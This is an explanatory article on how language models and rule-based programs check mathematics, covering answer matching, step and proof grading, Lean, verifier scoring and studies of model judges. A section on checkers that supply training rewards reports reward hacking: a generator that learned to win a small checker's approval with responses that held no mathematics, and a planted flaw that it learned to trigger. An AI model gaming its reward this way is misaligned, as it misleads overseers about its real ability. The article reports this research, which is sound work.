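# How well AI models check mathematics, from final answers to written and formal proofs

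## Four kinds of mathematical checking and how they are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write mathematics at every level, from school exercises to research papers. Increasingly, other language models check whether it is right, since there is too much for people to check themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified on the day of release. Within days it had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Developers also need automatic checking for training. Much recent progress comes from a method in which a model attempts a problem and receives a reward when a checker finds that its answer matches the known one.

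The generator is the model that writes a solution or proof, and the verifier is the program or model that judges it.

### One problem, checked four ways

Take a small problem: find the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every integer n. The answer is 6.

In the simplest check, the verifier compares a response's final answer with a reference answer (here the number 6) and ignores the reasoning. Suppose a response calculates 2³ − 2 = 6, 3³ − 3 = 24 and 4³ − 4 = 60, finds that their greatest common divisor is 6, and stops. It passes, even though these three cases show only that no larger number works, not that 6 always does. A correct final answer is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues note in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in competition mathematics. In reference-free verification, no reference answer exists, and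 the verifier sees only the problem and the response.

A step checker receives the problem and a solution cut into numbered steps, such as this one:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. These are three consecutive integers, so exactly one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.
3. Therefore 6 divides the product.
4. For n = 2 the value is 6, so no larger integer works.

Step 2 is false because 2, 3, 4 contains two even numbers. "At least one is even" would have been true, and the final answer is still correct. Pandit and colleagues asked verifiers for a yes or no on every step and, in a separate task, for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. A process reward model, trained specifically to score steps, gives each step a number, which is compared with a threshold to produce a verdict.

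A proof grader reads the whole argument and returns one verdict or mark. Sometimes it also receives a model solution or a marking scheme, which lists what earns points. Research groups differ on how much an error like the slip in step 2 matters. Pandit and colleagues count a response as correct only if every step is correct, so the solution above fails. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction repairs. The solution would probably pass under that rule. If so, a verifier that gave it the same verdict in both settings would be marked right in one and wrong in the other.

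For the last kind of check, the generator writes in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The problem becomes two formal statements, `∀ n : ℤ, 6 ∣ n^3 - n` and `∀ d : ℤ, (∀ n : ℤ, d ∣ n^3 - n) → d ∣ 6`. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, mechanically checks a formal proof of these statements and accepts or rejects it. The kernel would reject a proof that relied on the false claim in step 2, because that claim would itself need a proof. The kernel checks only the formal version, so a reader must still judge whether the two statements match the problem in words.

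What "accepted" means therefore depends on which of these procedures was used. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI work on open problems, says that natural-language screening, expert review and kernel checking "support different claims".

### Scoring a verifier

A verifier can reject correct work or accept incorrect work, and the standard scores measure these mistakes separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. A high TPR with a low TNR indicates over-acceptance, the tendency to accept incorrect work.

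"Positive" here means correct work, but usage varies. Liu calls a valid proof that the verifier rejected a false negative. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

Two averages combine the rates into one number:

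- balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2
- balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, so it drops sharply when either rate is low. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40 has a balanced accuracy of 0.675 but a balanced F1 of about 0.56. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar rates on the 888 expert-labelled proofs of Kong and colleagues, with a TPR of 96.4% and a TNR of 37.9%. The two averages can differ by much more. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge individual steps in 2025, it reached a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and a balanced F1 of 24.7. Those figures imply that one rate was near 98% and the other near 14%, which means that the model accepted almost every step.

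A verifier that tosses a coin scores 50% on both averages, because it accepts half of the correct items and rejects half of the incorrect ones. A prover that guesses scores close to zero, since random text is almost never a proof. The score from guessing also depends on the checking task, because the first wrong step is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. On the same 200 responses, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 on single steps and 89.7 on whole responses, but 70.6 when it had to name the first error.

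Nor does either average tell a user how far to trust an acceptance. That depends on how much of the incoming work is valid. Give the imagined verifier 1,000 proofs, of which 20% are valid:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Invalid proofs | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| All proofs | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Of the 670 proofs the verifier accepts, 190 are valid, about 28%. Its rejections are far more reliable, with 320 of 330 correct. If half of the proofs had been valid, 61% of the same verifier's acceptances would have been correct. A benchmark grader's results on a balanced sample can therefore overstate how reliable its acceptances are when fewer proofs are valid. The verifier for *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, exceeded 90% accuracy on a calibration task with 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs.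 If it accepted exactly 90% of valid proofs and rejected exactly 90% of invalid ones, 90% of its acceptances would be correct on that sample, but only about 70% would be correct if a fifth of the proofs were valid.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind set Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, to work on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed the agent's built-in verifier. Human graders reached a definite judgement on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem as Erdős had meant it. The team had too few experts to read the output on all 700 problems, so the verifier was still useful, but its TPR and TNR are unknown.

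An acceptance rate alone is even less informative. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers. The models proposed 125 proofs or counterexamples, and 84% of these passed review by a fresh copy of the model that had produced them. The paper makes clear that no expert checked the results. If the reviewer had the same rates as the imagined verifier, an 84% pass rate would mean that roughly 69% of the proposals were valid. If its TNR were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the same pass rate would mean that 27% were valid.

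Since accepted errors cause most of the harm in such settings, Liu prefers an asymmetric score, which caps the share of valid proofs that the verifier may reject and measures TNR under that cap. With the cap at 5%, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, working as a single judge, scored 0 on Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions, because only accepting every solution kept wrongful rejections low enough. Naik and colleagues also measure self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs of the same verifier agree. A verifier that always accepts is perfectly self-consistent, so this measure has to be read alongside TPR and TNR.

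### Why checking ought to be easier than solving

Factoring is the usual example. To find the prime factors of 8,051 by hand, you can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reach 83, the twenty-third prime. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Multiplication is still quick for numbers hundreds of digits long, but no known method on an ordinary computer finds their factors in reasonable time.

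The general version is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to verify is also quick to solve. It was still unsolved in late November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, long considered a "warmup" for the main question (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

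These arguments concern a checker that applies a fixed procedure to an object in a fixed format, as Lean's kernel does. A language model reading prose doesn't work this way, partly because written proofs contain ambiguities, unstated assumptions and leaps, as Naik and colleagues point out. The reader has to supply what the writer left out, and each omission is a small problem to solve. A model may also supply too much. In one of their cases, gpt-oss-120b filled in the missing part of an argument itself and then passed the proof, when it should have marked the gap as an error.

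The rest of the reason is how models check answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 open models and GPT-4o as judges of answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were given. On hard problems, their own solution was often wrong. Such errors appeared in 39.1% of their rejections of correct responses in the hard set. A verifier that solves the problem itself loses some or all of the expected advantage of checking over solving.

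A verifier needs only one confirmed error to reject a proof, and it can show that error to anyone. It has to check the whole proof to accept it reliably. If it checks only part of the proof and finds no errors there, it gives the same verdict as if it had checked everything and found none. That would produce the high TPR and low TNR in the examples above.

### Three measures of the gap

The generation–verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to check work and its ability to produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes a factual gap (recognising a capital city versus recalling it), a computational gap rooted in P versus NP, and an aesthetic gap (recognising great prose without being able to write it). Mathematics mainly involves the computational gap, whose size depends on which of three measures is used.

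**Verifier accuracy against solve rate.** The most direct comparison sets a model's score as a verifier beside its score as a generator. Pandit and colleagues compare the share of steps a model judges correctly with the share it writes correctly. Comparing raw scores can mislead because a verifier can be right by chance. In the tests of Kong and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b proved 2.2% of problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its TPR and TNR as a verifier give a balanced accuracy of 67%, but random guessing would give 50%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the best constant answer from a verifier's accuracy. The imagined verifier facing 80% invalid proofs has a plain accuracy of 51%, while rejecting every proof would score 80%, so its corrected score is −29 points.

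**The gain from filtering.** *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the generation–verification gap as the improvement in accuracy from filtering. A model writes many answers to a problem, judges each one, and discards those it scores poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the original batch. If a generator is right 20% of the time on a problem and the imagined verifier filters its answers, accuracy rises to 28%, a gap of 8 points. This verifier therefore has a positive gap, even though it did worse on corrected accuracy than rejecting every answer. For a single problem, filtering helps whenever the verifier's balanced accuracy exceeds 50%, however rare correct answers are, as long as there are some.

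A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gain by the room left for improvement. In the example that is 8.4 points out of 80, or about 10%. They drew 128 answers per problem from models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and found that a check that is easy according to complexity theory can still be too hard for a particular model. Generalised sudoku is a textbook example of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check, but on 4-by-4 sudoku the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained nothing from filtering, while the 72-billion-parameter version rose from 8.8% to about 26%. On trivia questions, which mostly depend on whether a model can recall a fact, the gap was below one point at every size.

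**Correlation across models.** The remaining measure shows whether the models that solve best also check best. Zhou and colleagues plotted the balanced accuracy of their 15 models against the rate at which each solved the problems itself. The two rose together over all problems, and the correlation was above 0.9 on those of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and stronger solvers were hardly better judges. The link is looser still with whole proofs and newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 came second of eleven models in proving Kong and colleagues' undergraduate problems, at 59.0%, but last in balanced F1 for its verdicts, just behind gpt-oss-120b, which had proved 20.5%. A correlation cannot show which task is easier, because it would be just as high if every model checked worse than it solved. It is useful for deciding whether the best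 available prover should also do the checking.

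## Matching a final answer against a known answer

Most mathematics benchmarks, and most of the rewards used in training, rely on the simplest of the four checks, which compares the final answer with a reference answer. The verifier can be a rule-based program or a language model that reads both answers and decides whether they match. Matching is difficult because the same number or formula can be written in many ways.

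### How a rule-based checker works

Suppose the reference answer is one half, stored as `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians and language models typeset formulas. A response ends with `\boxed{0.5}`. A rule-based checker takes three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer, usually by finding the last `\boxed{}` in the response. Here that gives `0.5`.
2. It normalises both answers, removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces or a second command for the same fraction. Here nothing changes.
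3. It tests whether the two are equivalent. A string test compares them character by character and rejects `0.5`. A numerical test evaluates the fraction and accepts. A symbolic test uses an algebra program such as SymPy to subtract one answer from the other and simplify. The result is 0, so this test accepts too.

Checkers combine these tests in different ways. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to detect wrong answers by small open models, used a string test for MATH, a set of competition problems. It added a numerical test only when both answers were plain numerals. Under that rule, `\dfrac{1}{2}`, `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}` all match, but `\frac{1}{2}` and `0.5` do not, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the study compared numbers, so 64 and 64.00 counted as the same answer.

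A checker can fail to find an answer, parse it correctly or recognize that it equals the reference. The checker for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to look for a fixed closing phrase, so it found no answer in a response ending "he has \boxed{5} cars". It also parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and rejected 0.333333 where the reference was 1/3. Hugging Face later re-graded all 3,751 submitted models with a new checker, Math-Verify. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores on the 1,324 hardest problems rose by 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because the old checker could not extract their boxed answers.

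The decimal 0.333333 is not equal to 1/3, so whether to count it as a match is a choice. A checker that accepts it needs a tolerance, which can also let wrong answers through.

### An audit without human labels

People usually test a checker by labelling a sample of responses as right or wrong and comparing those labels with its verdicts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided the labelling by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}`. The rewritten answers are still correct, so any rejection is an error. The same approach can also produce answers that are known to be wrong, for example by adding 1 to a numerical answer, and a checker that accepts one of these has made an error.

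From 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite, Xin obtained 307,420 verdicts by four verifiers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, set to read either LaTeX or plain expressions. The others were a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project and a cascade that tries a string test, then a numerical test, then a symbolic one. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite that it claims to handle, with these results for correct answers:

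| Verifier | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The cascade never rejected a rewrite that it could process, but it crashed on or failed to parse about one in eight. A score based only on the verdicts it returned would leave out those failures and make it look perfect.

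Whitespace and punctuation caused most of Math-Verify's failures, accounting for 93.0% of them in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the other. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The 93.0% partly reflects Xin's choice of tests, because half of the rewrites given to the LaTeX configuration changed whitespace or punctuation. But it rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and none of the 2,062 unreduced fractions, which take some arithmetic to recognise.

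Of the four verifiers, only the cascade had the tolerance problem. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Its numerical test allows a relative error of 0.01%, and an error of one is exactly 0.01% of 10,000.

Models do not produce these variants at equal rates, so Xin's percentages do not estimate how many correct answers a checker rejects in practice. Estimating that requires labeled model responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular rule-based checkers on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher in every case.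 Recall, another name for the TPR, ranged from 78% to 95%. The checkers rejected 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n.

Recall was also lower when stronger models generated the answers. These models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to have more complicated forms, so a rule-based checker is likely to underestimate the accuracy of the best models the most.

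### Language models as answer checkers

A language model can recognise 45° and π/4 as the same angle without being given a rule, but developers usually add some rules anyway. For instance, the grading instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) state that 1/2 is equivalent to 0.5.

Models and rules grade simple answers almost identically. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions with official human error rates, reports that GPT-5 and exact matching agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers. GPT-5 accepted 351 responses that exact matching rejected, and rejected 132 that exact matching accepted.

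Graders disagree much more often about formulas. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, graded 997 responses with both a strict symbolic checker and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the symbolic checker rejected, and rejected one that the checker accepted. The AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, supplied 299 of the 997 responses but only two of the 127.

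To find out which grader was right, one of the researchers judged 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict, and could decide 34. In 18, the answer was correct and the symbolic checker had failed to parse or match it. In six, the reference answer was defective. In the other ten, GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted the response, and eight of those responses stopped before reaching an answer. Scaling these results up to all 127 disagreements gives about 87 errors due to the symbolic checker or the reference and about 40 due to GPT-5.5. The 87 is large compared with the 168 responses the symbolic checker accepted, and the 40 is about one in seven of GPT-5.5's acceptances.

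Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found the same pattern, with answer-matching rules erring mostly by rejecting correct answers and model judges leaning towards accepting wrong ones. In one study they cite, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct work rejected) and no false positives on 500 MATH problems, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. This is partly because a rule accepts only what it can match, so it rejects anything it cannot read. A model does not reject by default, and can give credit for reasoning that looks promising.

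The pattern has exceptions, some of which involve complicated answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built a test called Principia VerifyBench from problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They sampled 200 responses on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction. Two people labelled each response, and the team kept the 168 responses on which the two labels matched. Math-Verify was right on 5.95% of these and o3 on 94.05%.

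Those two figures must add up to 100% because exactly one of the two verifiers was right each time. The 5.95% is therefore Math-Verify's accuracy only where it disagreed with o3, not its accuracy on ordinary responses. When the two disagree about such answers, o3 is nearly always right. Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it erred in both directions, rejecting 70 of the 75 equivalent answers and accepting 88 of the 93 that were not equivalent. Since the team fixed the balance of the sample, the test cannot show which error is more common in practice, but it does show that rules can accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated enough.

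### When the checker supplies the reward

In a benchmark, a checker's errors distort a score. In training they change the model itself, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with different checkers supplying the reward. With rules alone, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. They then tried a hybrid checker, in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks every answer that the rules reject. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms without changing which answers the rules accept. With the hybrid, the score reached 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer.

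Training the small checker for its task raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on the answers that the rules had rejected. But it did worse than the untrained version as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of the generator's training, the checker's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses did not improve. The generator had learned to produce responses that the checker accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The generator's best score was 55.6, and its accuracy later collapsed. On another set of training problems, the model trained this way scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone.

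This kind of failure, known as reward hacking, does not show up when a checker is tested on a fixed set of responses, because none of those responses were produced to get past it. The checker's design seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues used a checker that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the trained model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. In another, a single planted flaw that the generator could learn to trigger cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. By this account, wrongful rejections are usually the safer error,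 because they withhold deserved rewards without rewarding bad work.

A checker's mistakes can still do a lot of harm in training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two collections of problems with three checkers. The model's average benchmark score before training was 13.3. On the collection where most answers were numbers or simple expressions, the choice of checker made little difference, and final scores ranged from 28.7 to 30.5. On the collection where all answers were complicated objects, the model reached 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker but only 16.3 with Math-Verify. With general-verifier, a small model trained to check answers, it fell to 9.5, below its starting score.

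General-verifier had agreed with the human labels on 82.7% of Principia VerifyBench, and Aggarwal and colleagues take the result as a sign that even a slightly imperfect checker can do serious damage. Its error rate is probably not the whole explanation. In Huang and colleagues' training runs it did better than rules alone, but it was easy to fool in their separate attack tests.

### How little mathematics the check needs

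Checking a final answer against a reference answer takes little problem-solving ability. Math-Verify, which cannot solve problems at all, recognised 88% to 95% of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' test and was almost never wrong when it accepted an answer. On Principia VerifyBench, the language model Qwen3-4B agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, where rejecting every answer would have scored 55%. It solved 27% of problems from the same source, or 41% when it reasoned at length first. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, compared 159 constructed answers to AIME problems with the reference answers. It accepted two wrong answers and rejected no correct ones.

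Of the four kinds of checking by language models and rules, matching a final answer against a known answer has the widest generation–verification gap, and some developers take care to keep solving separate from checking. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, the instructions to the answer judge include "Do not solve the problem independently" and state that the reference answer is authoritative. The only mathematics left for the judge is recognising equivalent forms of the answer, which is trivial for whole numbers but can take substantial work for a piecewise function.

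The gap is this wide only because a person or model has already solved the problem. If their answer is wrong, the checker repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues found ten defective reference answers in their set of 354 problems, including one that gave 4,884 as the largest palindrome meeting certain conditions when the correct value was 49,894. A judge that follows MathArena's instructions would mark 49,894 wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues had no human solutions for the 248,748 problems in their training collection, so they had GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times and used the answer that at least five attempts agreed on. Checking against these answers was still easy, but the verdicts could be no more reliable than the answers themselves.

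Even with a perfect reference answer, a response with an invalid proof can pass, like the one that answered 6 after checking three values of n³ − n. MathArena's instructions state that a correct guess counts as correct. Multiple-choice questions make it even easier to be right without a derivation. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of university-level questions, the scores of leading models fell by 10% to 20%. On a question about group representations, Qwen3-235B had found the right option by working backwards from the choices. Without them, it made false assumptions and got the wrong answer.

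## Judging a final answer without a key

A verifier often has no reference answer to match, for instance when it picks the best of several answers to a user's question. This makes checking harder. In *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of answer checking on reasoning problems, Llama-4-Scout judged 90.0% of responses correctly with the reference answer and 74.0% without it. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.3% to 75.0%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way.

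### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues studied what the verdicts depend on when there is no reference. They used each of 15 models as both generator and verifier, which gave 225 pairings. The open models had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics part of the study used 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. Each model answered each problem 64 times, giving about 2.25 million responses. Math-Verify labelled the responses, and other matching programs and two language models rechecked the ones it rejected.

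The verifiers did not see the reference answer. For each generator and problem, they judged eight responses, four correct and four incorrect where the 64 samples allowed it. They wrote an explanation before giving each verdict. A problem's difficulty score is the average success rate of the 15 models, so a low score means a hard problem.

### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

In every model family, the share of correct answers that verifiers accepted (the true positive rate, or TPR) fell steadily from the easiest quarter of the problems to the hardest. The share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) showed no clear trend.

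In one of the hardest problems (difficulty score 0.075), Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two works, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, rejected the response. It counted only one particular ball as correct and gave the probability as 1/5, though one ball out of six would give 1/6.

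To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct responses at each level of difficulty. It looked for verdicts in which GPT-4o had worked out at least part of its own solution and made a mistake in it. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder, and appeared in 39.1% of wrongful rejections in the hard set. The other 61% or so had some other cause, or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

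Checking by re-solving would also explain why difficulty affects TPR and not TNR. A verifier that gets the problem wrong rejects every answer that differs from its own. It therefore rejects the correct answer, but also nearly every incorrect one, because two wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem rarely match. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers often match. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it accepts none of the correct responses and about half of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Verifiers did score below 50% on the hardest logic questions in the study, some of which had three options.

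A verifier could also judge by difficulty alone, accepting answers to problems that look easy and rejecting answers to problems that look hard. To avoid this, Shi and Jin (2025) trained the verifier in *Heimdall* only on problems that had both right and wrong sampled solutions. A verifier that judged by difficulty would have a lower TNR on easy problems than on hard ones, but Zhou and colleagues did not find that.

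You can check some answers without solving the problem again. Shi and Jin distinguish forward checking, which follows the solution step by step, from backward checking, which tests whether a result fits the conditions in the problem, for example by putting a proposed root into an equation. Backward checking is efficient for equations and for formulas for the terms of a sequence. It doesn't help with the two bags, because there is nothing to put 1/3 into. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, similarly found that verification improved accuracy more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

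### Strong generators and accepted errors

TNR depended mostly on which model had made the error. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the strong generator's errors did not simply come from harder problems. TNR fell in the same way for nearly all the verifiers. TPR changed much less, and rose slightly as generators got stronger.

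In another of their examples, one verifier judges a weak and a strong generator on the same problem. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly. It then added the case where exactly one of them picks 2, which it had just written gives an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, calculated everything else correctly and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, although it had solved the problem correctly in the other test.

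A verifier does not always re-solve the problem, even when doing so would prevent a mistake. Models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. *S2J* (2025) found that this happens at rates between 14.9% and 35.2%, depending on the model.

Contradictions are visible in the text of a response, unlike missing cases. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 incorrect responses for surface-level errors, which they define as contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its incorrect responses contained such an error. This is consistent with strong generators' errors being harder to see, but it does not show that having fewer surface-level errors is the only reason.

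*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested visibility more directly by altering solutions. Its largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a computational step removed, and 2.0% of intact solutions. A judge has to reconstruct the intended derivation to notice an omission. These judges had to say only whether the answer followed, so it was defensible to pass a solution if a reader could fill in the missing step. GPT-4o's omission in the primes problem was worse because it changed the answer.

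Weak judges can miss even obvious errors. In one example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a weak judge accepted a short, tidy response that gave 1,550 as the answer to a school word problem, when the correct answer was 12,000. The response evaluated 3 × 2000 − 500 as 550, did not double the result and got the name of a city wrong.

### How much the verifier's own ability helps

Zhou and colleagues found the closest link between solving and judging at medium difficulty, but even there, better solvers were only modestly better judges. On problems with a difficulty score between 0.4 and 0.5, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75% as a judge, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

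On harder problems, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Zhou and colleagues think that reliable judging requires more solving ability than either model had. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Once a model can solve a problem, its accuracy as a judge depends on whether it notices the kind of error that GPT-4o made with the primes.

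An earlier paper, *JudgeBench* (2024), found a simpler relationship. The accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges closely followed their accuracy as solvers, though they judged mathematics significantly better than they solved it. Those judges compared two responses, which is easier than judging one on its own. With written proofs, the link depends on the measure. Kong and colleagues found that proving ability had a correlation of 0.784 with TNR but only 0.214 with balanced F1.

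A correlation across models leaves open whether better solving causes better judging. Models that solve well also tend to be larger and to have had more training of every kind. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three small models and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another to judge its own solutions. They then measured how accurately each copy judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

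| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems did not improve the smallest model's judging and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better judging. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, is an exception, since its judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. The effect of learning to judge on solving was more consistent across the three models. Copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve, averaging 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest model and scoring slightly higher than the solving-trained copies for the other two.

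### Filtering answers by verdict

The gain from filtering depends on the verifier's TPR and TNR. If a generator is right with probability p on a problem, the accuracy of the answers that survive is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

In a hypothetical example, a weak generator is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers (TPR) and rejects 70% of its wrong ones (TNR). Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 82%. A stronger generator is right 75% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot, so the same verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects only 30% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises its accuracy to 80%, slightly below the weaker generator's.

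Something close to this happened with two of Google's Gemma2 models. On 181 fairly easy problems, with difficulty scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 10.3 points lower than the 27-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. Over all the mathematics problems the effect was smaller, with filtering mostly closing between 30% and 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

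Using an expensive model only for checking can also save money. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o answered correctly 95.2% of the time, using an average of 482 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Qwen3-4B, a small model, was right 93.8% of the time on its own and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers, which took 193 GPT-4o tokens per answer. Qwen3-4B's own tokens add to the cost, but they are much cheaper.

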